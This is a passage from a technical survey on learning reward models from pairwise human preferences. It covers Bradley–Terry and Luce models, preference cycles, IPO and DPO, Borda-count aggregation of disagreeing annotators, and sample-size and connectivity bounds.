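Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) give the favourable case a psychological interpretation in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*. Under Luce's choice rule, a person has an implicit preference distribution p* over all possible responses and picks A over B with probability p*(A) / (p*(A) + p*(B)). Someone whose p* is three times as high for A as for B picks A 75% of the time. Dumoulin and colleagues prove that if an annotator follows this rule and any pair can come up, the log loss is lowest when e^r is proportional to p*, which makes the score r the logarithm of p* plus a constant.

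Luce's rule is the Bradley–Terry model with p* in place of e^r. Dividing each e^r by the total turns the Bradley–Terry scores for any finite list of responses into a probability distribution, so a good fit is no evidence that people have such distributions in their heads. Dumoulin and colleagues call the choice of rule "essentially an empirical question".

They tested the theorem on a simulated annotator whose responses are numbers between −10 and 10. The annotator's p* had a narrow peak at −2.5, with 40% of the probability, and a broader one at 2.5, with the other 60%. They drew 32,768 random pairs of numbers, generated choices between them by Luce's rule, and fitted a small neural network to those choices. The normalised e^r closely matched p*, including both peaks. Because the choices followed Luce's rule by construction, the experiment is evidence that ordinary training can find the optimum,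 but not that people choose this way.

Luce's rule leads to odd choices when the responses are texts of different lengths. A language model's probability for a text is the product of one probability per token (a word or piece of a word), so longer texts tend to have lower probabilities. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a language model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used it as p*. This synthetic annotator almost never generates a short sentence, but under Luce's rule it preferred sentences of 20 tokens or fewer to sentences of 30 or more 97% of the time. When they corrected each probability for length, the figure fell to 5%.

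They also prove that a model can recover p* under a whole family of other rules, including the length-corrected one, if the model assumes the same rule that the annotator follows. If it assumes a different rule, it recovers something else. DPO, for example, compares how much the policy has raised the probability of each response relative to its starting point. If the annotator follows Luce's rule, DPO ends up with a policy proportional to

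(starting policy) × (p*)^(1/β)

Suppose 75% of labels favour A over B, the starting policy is three times as likely to write B as A, and β is 1. DPO then makes A and B equally likely. If the annotator follows Luce's rule, p* favours A by three to one, and the policy does not match it. If the annotator instead judges improvement over the starting policy, the same labels imply that p* gives A and B equal probability, and the policy matches it exactly. No number of such labels can distinguish the two cases. Also, even if each person in a group follows Luce's rule, their pooled labels may not.

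### Shares of 60%, 60% and 90%

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 90% prefer A to C. The majorities agree on the order A, B, C, but the shares don't match the Bradley–Terry model, under which the first two imply that only 69% of people prefer A to C.

If annotators compare each pair equally often, the fit has to match each response's total wins. A's shares add up to 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5, B's to 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 and C's to 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. By symmetry the scores are s, 0 and −s, and A's predicted wins are right when

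1/(1 + e^(−s)) + 1/(1 + e^(−2s)) = 1.5

The solution is s ≈ 0.756. The fit predicts that 68% prefer A to B, 68% prefer B to C and 82% prefer A to C. This puts the three in the right order but gets every share wrong. A developer would hardly notice these errors from the loss, which averages 0.575, compared with 0.557 for perfect predictions.

Comparing the pairs in other proportions changes the predictions, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

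| Comparisons of A–B : B–C : A–C | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 68% | 68% | 82% |
| 1 : 1 : 10 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| 1 : 1 : 0 | 60% | 60% | 69% |
| 0 : 1 : 1 | 86% | 60% | 90% |

The last two rows have no loop, so the fit matches both pairs that annotators compared, but it misses the third by more than 20 percentage points. Testing the model on held-out labels for the same two pairs would not reveal the error.

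Changing the proportions cannot reverse the order in this example, but it can in others. Suppose 55% prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C. A majority prefers A to either alternative. If annotators compare each pair equally often, B's shares add up to 1.35 and A's to only 1.1, because B does well against C, so the fit ranks B first and predicts that only 41% prefer A to B. A comes first only if annotators compare A with B more than 3.5 times as often as they compare each of the other pairs. A Bradley–Terry model can therefore get the majority preference wrong even when it is fitted to unlimited, honest labels.

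The fit can also correctly rank the majority's choice first when the developer wants the option with the highest average quality. *AnyRank* (2026), a method for ranking policies, gives an example with three policies. One scores 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, another scores 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0, and the third, which is much less variable, averages 0.85. If the third scores 0.85 every time, it loses 70% of its comparisons with the second, because a success scores 1. A Bradley–Terry fit therefore ranks the second policy above the third despite its lower average, and more comparisons only increase confidence in that ranking. The comparisons record which policy did better but not by how much, so they omit the information needed to rank the third policy first.

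### Cycles and models without scores

Preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. This can happen even if every individual has a consistent ranking. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score, so if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C. No set of scores can therefore represent the cycle. If annotators compare all the pairs equally often, each response wins half its comparisons, so the fitted scores are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. If they never compare A with C, the model ranks A first and predicts that 69% of people prefer it to C, when only 40% do.

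A better neural network doesn't solve this problem. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* separates the error caused by a crude internal representation of responses from the error caused by forcing preferences into one score. The second error remains even if the representation is perfect. A crude representation can hide a cycle in the preferences by treating different responses as alike and averaging over them.

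A model can represent cycles by reading both responses together and predicting the share directly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, point out two drawbacks. The number of predictions grows with the square of the number of responses, so ranking 64 responses takes 2,016 predictions instead of 64 scores. The prediction also depends on which response comes first, even after training on randomly ordered pairs.

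Their alternative, the General Preference Model, gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version response A has two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and the log odds of A over B are

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping A and B reverses the sign, so the two predicted shares always add to 100%. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If the two numbers are treated as coordinates and three responses are spaced evenly around a circle, each response beats the next by the same margin, and the last beats the first by that margin too. With enough numbers per response, the model can represent any set of shares, and it still needs to process each response only once.

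Zhang and colleagues tested their model on artificial cycles built from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated feedback on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. On four such datasets, their model predicted 100% of choices correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. They describe the Bradley–Terry result as close to guessing, but a model that gives each response a single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a three-response cycle right, or about 67%. Because the cycles were artificial, the experiment provides little evidence of how common cycles are in people's judgements of text.

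Their model also did better on RewardBench. Its average rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small language model (2 billion parameters) and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one (8 billion). Cycles seem unlikely to explain this, since a single score is enough to put the better of two responses first. The extra numbers may have made the model easier to train. Zhang and colleagues also report the best result from four model sizes, which slightly favours their method.

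They then trained language models against both kinds of reward and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the models' answers with its own. Policies trained with the General Preference Model won more often, but they also wrote longer answers. When win rates were corrected for length, the policies trained with Bradley–Terry rewards were ahead in all four settings by the third round of training. In one setting, the General Preference Model policy led by 45.6% to 42.1% before the correction, and the Bradley–Terry policy led by 40.0% to 36.1% after it.

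Without scores, it is also unclear what the policy should optimize, because when preferences form a cycle, every response in it loses to another. Zhang and colleagues average each response's log odds of being preferred over a sample of the policy's own responses. This again gives each response a single score, although the score changes as the policy does. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same preference model but keeps its dimensions separate for longer during training.

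Other recent models split preferences into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic remainder, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) does for language models. The Covariate-Assisted model makes the split on log odds. Splitting the shares of 60%, 60% and 90% this way gives adjacent scores 0.87 apart, which correspond to shares of 70%, 70% and 85%, and leaves a remainder of 0.46 on each pair. So preferences can have a sizeable cyclic part even when the majorities agree on an order.

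### Squared loss on comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model has a different problem when annotators nearly always agree. Raising the share who prefer A to B from 99% to 99.9% widens the score gap by 2.3, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. If everyone prefers A, the gap must be infinite. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best policy under the usual RLHF objective then never writes B, however high the developer sets β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. This is because the best policy multiplies the starting policy's odds of A over B by e^(gap/β), which is infinite for any β when the gap is infinite.

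Small samples of labels are often unanimous, although few real preferences are. If the true share favouring A is 80%, three labels will all favour A about half the time, and a single label always gives an observed share of 0% or 100%. Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF largely avoids this problem because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its score gaps finite. Underfitting the labels in this way protects the policy, and DPO loses that protection because it has no separate reward model.

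Their alternative is identity preference optimization (IPO). A response's reward is its average preference share against responses drawn from a comparison policy. If that policy draws equally from all the alternatives, this reward is the Borda count. The reward stays between 0 and 1, so β keeps its effect. Suppose everyone prefers A to B, and both the starting and comparison policies write each half the time. A faces itself half the time, which counts as a tie, so its average share is 75%, and B's is 25%. The best policy then writes A 62% of the time if β is 1 and more than 99% of the time if β is 0.1. DPO's best policy writes A all the time at both values of β.

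One can train towards this reward directly from labels. Let h be the amount by which training has raised the policy's log odds of the chosen response over the rejected one. IPO minimises the average of

(h − 1/(2β))²

This is a least-squares fit to labels of +1 and −1, each multiplied by 1/(2β). For a single pair where a share p of the labels prefer A to B, the minimum is at h = (p − ½)/β. This equals 0.1/β when the share is 60% and reaches its maximum of 0.5/β when the labels are unanimous.

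Azar and colleagues define IPO's objective without the Bradley–Terry assumption, but IPO still reduces each response to one number. When three equally frequent comparisons have preference shares of 60%, 60% and 90%, fitting them by squared loss and converting the fitted differences back into shares gives 67%, 67% and 83%. This is hardly closer to the original shares than log loss gets, and the advantage of squared loss is in controlling the policy.

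Azar and colleagues' evidence comes from very small examples. One has three responses and one label per pair, with A preferred to both B and C, and B preferred to C. DPO put all its probability on A at every value of β they tried, while IPO stayed near the starting policy when β was high.

In another example, the fourth of four responses beats each of the others 75% of the time, and the first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the other two. They report that DPO chose the first response and IPO the fourth, and attribute this to the 99% preference. But if annotators compared all the pairs equally often, a complete Bradley–Terry fit would also rank the fourth response highest, because its average share is 69% and the first one's is 50%, counting each response as tied with itself. The difference must therefore come partly from how they sampled the pairs or ran the training.

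*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes IPO's fixed target because, with one label per pair, IPO aims for the same margin whether the chosen response is clearly better or only slightly better. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can reach zero IPO loss on a pair and still be more likely to write the rejected response. If β is 0.5, reaching the target multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by e, about 2.7. A policy that started out ten times as likely to write the rejected response therefore ends up 3.7 times as likely to write it. Training has still moved the odds in the right direction by exactly the intended amount, so anyone using the policy as a reward model should look at how much training changed the probabilities, not at the probabilities themselves.

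## What does one reward model learn from people who disagree?

A preference dataset usually pools labels from people whose rankings differ. A reward model's input doesn't identify who made each choice, so the model gives a response the same score for everyone. How developers fit the model determines whose view prevails.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the annotator's understanding of "better", the day of the week, or a random lapse of judgement. The paper models all of these the same way, as influences on a response's utility, meaning how good the response is for the person judging it. The annotator picks the response with the higher utility, and the label records that choice without the context.

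Hidden context can also come from the developer's instructions. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. A model trained on both sets isn't given the instruction, though the prompt often indicates it, because most of the harmlessness prompts are attempts to elicit something harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues removed this clue by having GPT-3.5 relabel half the data under the opposite instruction. They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for a model trained on both. The combined model might have done better if trained on the original labels,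 because the prompts would often have indicated which instruction applied.

### A vote by Borda count

Suppose annotators compare all pairs equally often, labels are unlimited, and each response has its own freely adjustable score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit then ranks responses by Borda count, the share of comparisons a response wins, averaged over all the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

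The proof relies on the best-fitting model predicting each response's total wins exactly. If A has a higher score than B, the model predicts that A does better than B against every third response and beats B more than half the time, so A's predicted total is higher than B's. A's actual total is therefore higher too. This holds whatever causes the disagreement, but it guarantees only the order of the responses, not the predicted shares.

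Consider a population with three kinds of people:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | A | B | C |
| 40% | B | C | A |
| 5% | C | B | A |

55% of people prefer A to both B and C, and 95% prefer B to C. The shares preferring B in its two comparisons add up to 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40, compared with 1.10 for A and 0.50 for C, so the fitted reward model ranks B first.

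| | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 55% | 55% | 95% |
| Fitted share | 39% | 71% | 79% |

Without C, the reward model would have scored A highest, because the labels would only compare A with B, and 55% of people prefer A. Including C, the favourite of 5% of people, makes the model score B above A.

A's supporters, 55 of every hundred people, could also get their way by lying. If more than 30 of them claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall below A's. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda elections are well known for giving voters this incentive. Paid annotators probably have little reason to lie, but people who rate a chatbot they use every day might.

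### When does the ranking match average utility?

Developers may want to rank responses by their average utility across people rather than by how often they win. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which the two rankings agree. Each person's utility for a response differs from that response's average by some amount. If these deviations are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by average utility. The result also requires a technical condition, which ordinary distributions such as the normal one satisfy. Because opinions about every response are equally spread out, a response with a higher average wins more often against any given rival than one with a lower average.

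Random errors of judgement may well be independent and identically distributed, but deviations that come from disagreement between people often aren't. In the 55/40/5 population, someone who likes A more than average tends to like B less than average, so the deviations aren't independent. They also aren't identically distributed if some responses divide people and others don't.

Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated such a case using numbers between 0 and 1 as the responses. Below 0.8, everyone's utility for a response equals the number. From 0.8 upwards, half of people get twice the number and the other half get zero, so the average utility still equals the number. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count instead of the average utility. A response at 0.9 has a Borda count of one half, the same as a response at 0.4, although its average utility is more than twice as high.

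The fit can fail to rank the response with the highest average utility first, even when majorities also favour that response. Suppose D is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, E is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and F is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. Majorities of 60% prefer D to both E and F, and 90% prefer E to F, so majority votes and averages agree on the order D, E, F. But the shares of people who prefer each response to the other two add up to 1.2 for D (0.6 + 0.6) and 1.3 for E (0.4 + 0.9), so the fit puts E first.

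### Comparisons can't always reveal average utility

The labels don't contain enough information for any fitting method to solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with an example of two responses, A and B. A has a utility of 0 for everyone, and half of people prefer B. If B has a utility of 3 for them and −1 for everyone else, its average utility is 1, so B is better. If B has a utility of 1 for them and −3 for everyone else, its average is −1, so A is better. The labels split evenly in both cases, so any method that uses only the labels must give the same ranking in both, and that ranking is wrong in one of them.

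In this proof people always choose what they prefer. The impossibility result of Shirali and colleagues also covers people who choose less consistently when they care less, under any continuous relation between utility and choice, including the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that, under Bradley–Terry, 60% of people gain 1.5 in utility from getting A instead of B, and choose A 82% of the time. The other 40% lose 3.72 and choose A about 2% of the time. Half the labels then favour A, as they would if everyone were indifferent, even though A is worse than B by 0.59 on average.

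Least-squares regression on utilities does converge to the average, whatever the hidden context, just as a fit to ratings approximates the average rating. This requires people to be able to report their utilities on a common scale. The 55/40/5 population shows how much depends on the scale:

| How much people care | Average for A | Average for B | Average for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last choice is worth 0, second 1 and first 2 to everyone | 1.10 | 1.40 | 0.50 |
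| The same, but A is worth 10 to the 55% who rank it first | 5.50 | 1.40 | 0.50 |
| The same as the top row, but C is worth 30 to the 5% who rank it first | 1.10 | 1.40 | 1.90 |

Each person ranks the options the same way in all three rows, but each row has a different winner. So someone has to decide what a unit of utility means before running the regression, and annotators have to avoid exaggerating.

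### Is it a mistake to put B first?

Someone who believes in majority rule would clearly choose A. It beats both B and C in head-to-head votes, which makes it what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. If a developer deployed A, no proposal to replace it with B or C would win a majority. This argument doesn't require measuring how much people care, and A's victory over B doesn't depend on whether C exists.

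Majority rule has drawbacks too. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps mostly well-off students apply to university. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give that information a low score. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students may not find out how to pay for university. The Borda count gives the same result, because it always matches majority rule when there are only two options.

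Advocates of the Borda count can point out that B is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 45% of people. The Borda count also equals average utility when each step up a ranking is worth the same to everyone, as in the top row of the table. That is a reasonable guess when nothing is known about how strongly people feel. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count replaces each person's utility for a response with its percentile among that person's utilities for all the responses. This limits the influence of people with extreme utilities, which hurts the poorer students but also stops a few fanatics from outweighing everyone else.

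Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, among rules that award points for each position in a voter's ranking, only the Borda count (or a rule equivalent to it) can be calculated from preference shares. Preference shares aren't enough to count first choices, for example. If one person ranks the responses B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B, every pair splits evenly, as it does if the rankings are A, B, C and C, B, A. But A is nobody's first choice in the first case and one person's in the second.

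Developers can apply majority rule, which doesn't award points for positions, to ordinary comparisons. They would fit a model that directly predicts the share of people who prefer one response to the other in each pair, then rank each response by its majority wins minus its majority losses (the Copeland rule). *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests bringing rules of this kind into DPO.

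Shirali and colleagues favour the average reward, partly because Bradley–Terry choices fix each type of person's scores only up to a constant. Suppose one type scores A at 2 and B at 1, and another scores A at 0 and B at 1. A rule that maximises the lower of the two types' scores picks B. Adding 5 to both of the second type's scores changes none of its choices, but the rule now picks A. An average avoids this problem because the constant raises A and B equally. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted average ranks the options the same way under all scores that fit the choices.

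The argument does not fix the weights, and Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. It also assumes that a unit of score means the same thing for every type. If hesitant people care just as much as decisive people but waver more, they get smaller scores and so have less influence on the average.

The hardest objection to answer is that the Borda count depends on which alternatives happen to be in the data. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types of people score three responses. One type scores them 6, 1 and 4, and the other scores them 3, 9 and 4. Raising the third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% moves the first response ahead of the second, even though the second has the higher average score.

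Shirali and colleagues also looked at 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, treating the possible answers as responses. Changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative could change the Borda ranking on 306 questions (20%) and the winner on 136. These figures depend on utilities they inferred from how many people in each political group gave each answer. The results are evidence that realistic disagreement can make the Borda count unstable, but not that reward models for text change their rankings as often.

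The fitted share of 39% for A over B is wrong whichever rule one favours. A developer who wants B as a compromise can defend the ranking, but anyone who reads the model's output as the fraction of people who prefer A will believe that most people prefer B.

### Why ordinary reward modelling often does better than this

The impossibility results show that a method can fail on some populations, but not that it fails on most. Further assumptions about people's preferences can rule these failures out. One such assumption is that whenever a majority prefers A to B, A gets at least as large a share of the votes as B against every other response. A then has more total wins than B, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to data where every pair is compared equally often agrees with every majority vote.

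This assumption is much weaker than the Bradley–Terry model. It holds for the shares of 60%, 60% and 90% that no set of scores can reproduce, which is why the fit ranked those responses correctly. It rules out cycles and the 55/40/5 population, where B does far better against C than A does. It seems plausible when responses differ mainly in quality, because a clearer or more accurate answer should do better against almost anything. It is less plausible when they differ in ways that divide people, such as politics or tone.

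Shirali and colleagues (2025) tested how well ordinary reward modelling handles disagreement by relabelling HH-RLHF with three simulated types of people, who preferred long, short and medium-length conversations. A reward model that ignored the types ranked the response with the higher average reward first on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for DPO. The reward model did far better than an impossibility theorem might suggest, but the simulated people disagreed only about length, and real disagreements may be harder to average.

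### Why anonymous labels hide the types

One could avoid a forced compromise by identifying groups of people with different preferences. But Saravanan and colleagues prove, for a single pair, that one can't tell from anonymous labels whether people consistently disagree with each other or each person wavers. The difference matters because lasting disagreement is a reason to give different people different answers, while wavering is a reason to average over more labels.

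Collecting labels on more pairs doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose 50% of people rank the responses A, B, C, 5% rank them B, A, C, 40% rank them B, C, A, and 5% rank them C, A, B. Then 55% prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C, exactly as in the 55/40/5 population. But only 50% of people have A as their first choice, and nobody ranks the responses C, B, A.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove a more general result. They assume that a person's reward for a response is a weighted sum of its features, such as length and formality, and that each person has their own weights. Suppose half the population has one set of weights and the other half has the same weights with the signs reversed. If the first half chooses A over B with probability 80%, the other half does so with probability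 20%, and the overall share is 50%. The overall share is 50% on every other pair too, whatever the weights are. A population divided over length therefore produces the same labels as one divided over formality, or one that doesn't care about either, even with infinitely many annotators who give one label each.

This is the primary proof behind a result in the survey by Raheja and Pochhi. They credit it to "Qin et al.", but the paper they cite is by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis. The survey also says that identifying people's preferences requires rankings of three or more responses. That claim is stronger than what the proof shows, because the proof covers only one binary label per person.

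### What more data can reveal

Asking each person once to pick the best of three responses can be enough to learn how preferences vary across a population. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a 2012 econometrics theorem by Fox and others. Their model represents each person's preferences as weights on features of the responses. With unlimited people and enough variety in the responses, these choices determine how the weights are distributed across the population.

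A third option helps distinguish disagreement from indifference. Suppose half of people want long answers and half want short ones. Given a long and a medium answer, or a medium and a short one, each person picks the one closer to the length they want 88% of the time. Every pair then splits evenly across the population. But if people choose from all three answers, the medium one wins only 12% of the time, because few people on either side like it best. If everyone were indifferent, it would win 33% of the time.

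The theorem recovers the distribution of weights, not which person has which weights, and it relies on the assumed formula for choices. Full rankings of three responses require less theory. If people report their rankings accurately, the developer can count how many people give each ranking, and those counts distinguish the 55/40/5 population from the one with the same shares.

Collecting several binary labels from each person also helps, provided the dataset records which labels came from the same person. When people label the same pair more than once, their labels reveal lasting disagreement between them. Labels on different pairs can show which preferences go together, such as whether people who like long answers also like formal ones. A fixed number of binary labels per person can distinguish many populations that single labels can't, though not every possible one.

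Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to bring DPO closer to the average reward. Suppose A scores 3 points higher than B for half of people and 1 point lower for the other half. The average gap is 1 point in A's favor, which corresponds to 73% of labels favoring A. But the actual share is the average of 95% and 27%, or 61%, so a model fitted to it gives a gap of only 0.45. The error depends largely on how much the gap varies between people. Shirali and colleagues prove that standard estimation methods can't estimate this variance from anonymous labels, but that two labels from the same person are enough. Their correction would lower the share that corresponds to a gap of 1 from 73% to 55%. That is below the actual 61%, but it roughly halves the error.

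In a simulation with three groups who wanted different responses, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise between them, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward.

With unlimited data and a label from every type of person on every pair, a developer can recover the average of the types' scores exactly. Shirali and colleagues do this by training only on pairs where all the types' labels agree. In the same example, both types choose A 25.6% of the time and both choose B 3.5% of the time. The ratio is about 7.4, or e², where the exponent 2 is the sum of the two types' score gaps between A and B. Unanimous labels therefore follow a Bradley–Terry model whose scores are the sums of the types' scores, and dividing by the number of types gives the average.

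The method wastes a lot of data because the two types disagree on this pair 71% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of the kind DPO uses must discard every disagreement to find the best policy. Fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the scores avoids this waste. On the relabelled HH-RLHF data, training on unanimous labels raised the reward model's agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%. However, the simulated annotators kept labelling each pair until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

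Developers usually don't know people's types in advance, so Chidambaram and colleagues infer them from each annotator's labels with a method called expectation–maximisation. It starts with several copies of a language model, one for each supposed type. It calculates how probable each annotator's choices are under each copy, then retrains every copy, giving more weight to annotators who probably belong to its type. If one copy gives each of an annotator's choices a probability of 80% and another gives each 40%, five labels favour the first copy by 32 to 1, whereas one label would favour it by only 2 to 1. Shirali and colleagues object that the method has no guarantees and that identifying the types requires further assumptions.

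Even a developer who knows everyone's type has to choose how to combine their preferences. Chidambaram and colleagues propose minimising the largest regret, where a type's regret is how much worse off it is than under its own best policy. This can select a different option from maximising average utility. Take the 55/40/5 population with steps of equal size, but give C a utility of 10 for the 5% who rank it first. B then has the highest average utility, at 1.40, compared with 1.10 for A and 0.90 for C. However, B leaves each of that 5% nine units worse off than their best option would, while C leaves nobody more than two units worse off, so minimising the largest regret selects C.

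## How many labels are needed, and on which pairs?

Most of the results on Bradley–Terry fits and Borda counts assume unlimited labels. With a limited number, even the estimate for a single pair has sampling error. If 60% of people prefer A to B and n randomly drawn annotators give one label each, the fraction who choose A has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / n). To be 95% confident that this fraction is within 5 percentage points of the truth, 1.96 standard errors must be at most 0.05, which takes about 369 labels. Getting within 2.5 points takes four times as many.

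Finding which response the majority prefers takes fewer labels, unless people are almost evenly split. With 65 labels, a response that 60% of people prefer gets a majority of them about 95% of the time. Reaching 95% takes only three labels if 90% of people prefer the response, but about 6,800 if 51% do.

Few datasets come close to these numbers. Even MultiPref, with four labels per comparison, has only about 42,000 labels in all. If its shares were all near 60%, estimating each one separately to within 5 points would take almost 3.9 million labels. With the usual single label per pair, a reward model has to learn about each pair mainly from labels on other pairs that share a response with it or have similar text.

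### When do finite scores exist?

Suppose each response has its own score, and one group of responses has won every comparison against the rest. Raising all the group's scores by the same amount makes those wins more probable under the model and doesn't change its predictions for comparisons within the group or within the rest. The log loss therefore keeps falling as the group's scores rise, and no finite scores minimise it. If annotators never compared the group with the rest, any gap between the two sets of scores fits the labels equally well.

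Ford proved in *Solution of a Ranking Problem from Binary Comparisons* (1957) that the fit has finite scores, unique up to a constant, exactly when each group has at least one win against the other no matter how the responses are split into two groups.

Small datasets rarely meet this condition. With three responses and one label on each pair, there are eight possible outcomes, and only the two in which the preferences form a cycle give finite scores. Even if annotators chose each label by tossing a coin, the scores would diverge 75% of the time. A prompt with one pair and one label cannot meet the condition.

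### Why one label per pair leads to overconfidence

A neural network uses the same weights to score every response, so labels on other prompts also constrain each score. If length were its only input and annotators had chosen the longer response in 600 of 1,000 pairs, no weight on length could match every label, and the fitted weight would stay finite. But a large enough network can use other differences between the texts to match every label. Once it does, doubling every score reduces the log loss further, so the predicted shares for the training pairs move towards 0% or 100%.

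If training adjusts the score gap on one pair directly, in small steps down the slope of the log loss, the predicted share for the response the annotator chose rises from 50% to 61% after one unit of training (the step size times the number of steps), 90% after ten units and 99% after a hundred. The size of the slope is one minus that share, so it shrinks as the share rises but never reaches zero.

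Early stopping ends training before the loss on the training labels reaches its minimum, usually when the loss on held-out labels starts to rise. Regularisation adds a penalty for large scores or large weights. In the one-pair example, a penalty of (λ/2) × gap² holds the prediction at 97% if λ is 0.01, 84% if λ is 0.1 and 60% if λ is 1.

These methods limit overconfidence, but they can't supply missing information. Suppose people split 60/40 on every pair in a set, each pair is labelled once, and the penalty holds every prediction at 60% for the response the annotator chose. The predictions are exactly right on the 60% of pairs where the annotator chose the response most people prefer, and favour the wrong response on the other 40%. Two annotators agree on such a pair only 52% of the time, so 52% is the best prediction from a single label. Predicting 99% instead raises the average log loss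 on new labels from 0.69 to 2.2. A model can do better than the 52% prediction only by learning from similar pairs.

### Margin and connectivity

Labels on some pairs can help a reward model order other pairs, but how much they help depends on which pairs annotators compared. Pukdee and colleagues bound a reward model's accuracy using two quantities, margin and connectivity. The margin of a pair is the absolute difference between its responses' true scores. A model orders the two responses correctly whenever its error in estimating that difference is smaller than the margin.

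Connectivity measures how tightly the compared pairs constrain the model's scores on the test responses. For any two score functions f and g that the model could represent, there is a ratio. Its numerator is the average squared difference between their score gaps on the compared pairs, and its denominator is the variance of f − g across the test responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take. If it is close to zero, two functions can make almost the same predictions on the compared pairs but score the test responses differently, so the labels can hardly distinguish them.

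The bound holds with high probability, for any positive k:

accuracy ≥ (fraction of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

D is a constant. Complexity is higher for more flexible models and falls as labels accumulate. The bound assumes that the labels follow a Bradley–Terry model that the network can represent. If the network can't represent it, some error remains no matter how many labels are collected, just as a misspecified model fitted to unlimited labels reaches only its best compromise between pairs.

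If each response has its own score and the test responses are equally likely, connectivity depends only on how often annotators compare each pair. It equals the number of responses times the Fiedler value of the comparison graph, which is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from those frequencies. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues had already derived error bounds containing the Fiedler value in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016). For ten responses, with the labels spread evenly over the compared pairs, it works out as follows:

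| Layout | Pairs compared | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 45 | 2.22 |
| One response against each of the others | 9 | 1.11 |
| Two groups of five, with all pairs inside each group and one pair between them | 21 | 0.14 |
| A chain, each response against the next | 9 | 0.11 |
| Two groups of five with no pair between them | 20 | 0 |

With 900 labels and responses of about equal quality, comparing every pair gives each score gap a standard error of 0.2, or about 5 percentage points in the share. The chain puts 100 labels on each link, but errors add up along it, so the gap between its two ends has a standard error of 0.6.

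A typical preference dataset has a connectivity of zero by this measure, because nobody has compared the new responses the model will have to score. Features link new responses to old ones. If the score is a weighted sum of features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the feature differences between compared responses, relative to how much the features vary among test responses. If annotators only compare responses of equal length, the labels contain no information about the weight on length. If the lengths of compared responses differ a tenth as much as those of test responses, estimating that weight takes roughly 100 times as many labels.

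*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) bounds the error in a reward model's fitted weights. The bound measures an error by how much it changes the model's predictions on the kinds of pairs annotators compared. Pukdee and colleagues use connectivity to extend the bound to other test responses.

For a fixed number of scores or weights, the squared error of a fit normally falls in proportion to 1/n, as it does for a single pair. The general bound falls no faster than 1/√n because it covers any class of functions, including neural networks. It also contains a factor that grows with the range of the scores, from about 10 if they lie between −1 and 1 to about 22,000 if they lie between −5 and 5. The bound is therefore useful for comparing ways of collecting data, but not for working out how many labels to buy.

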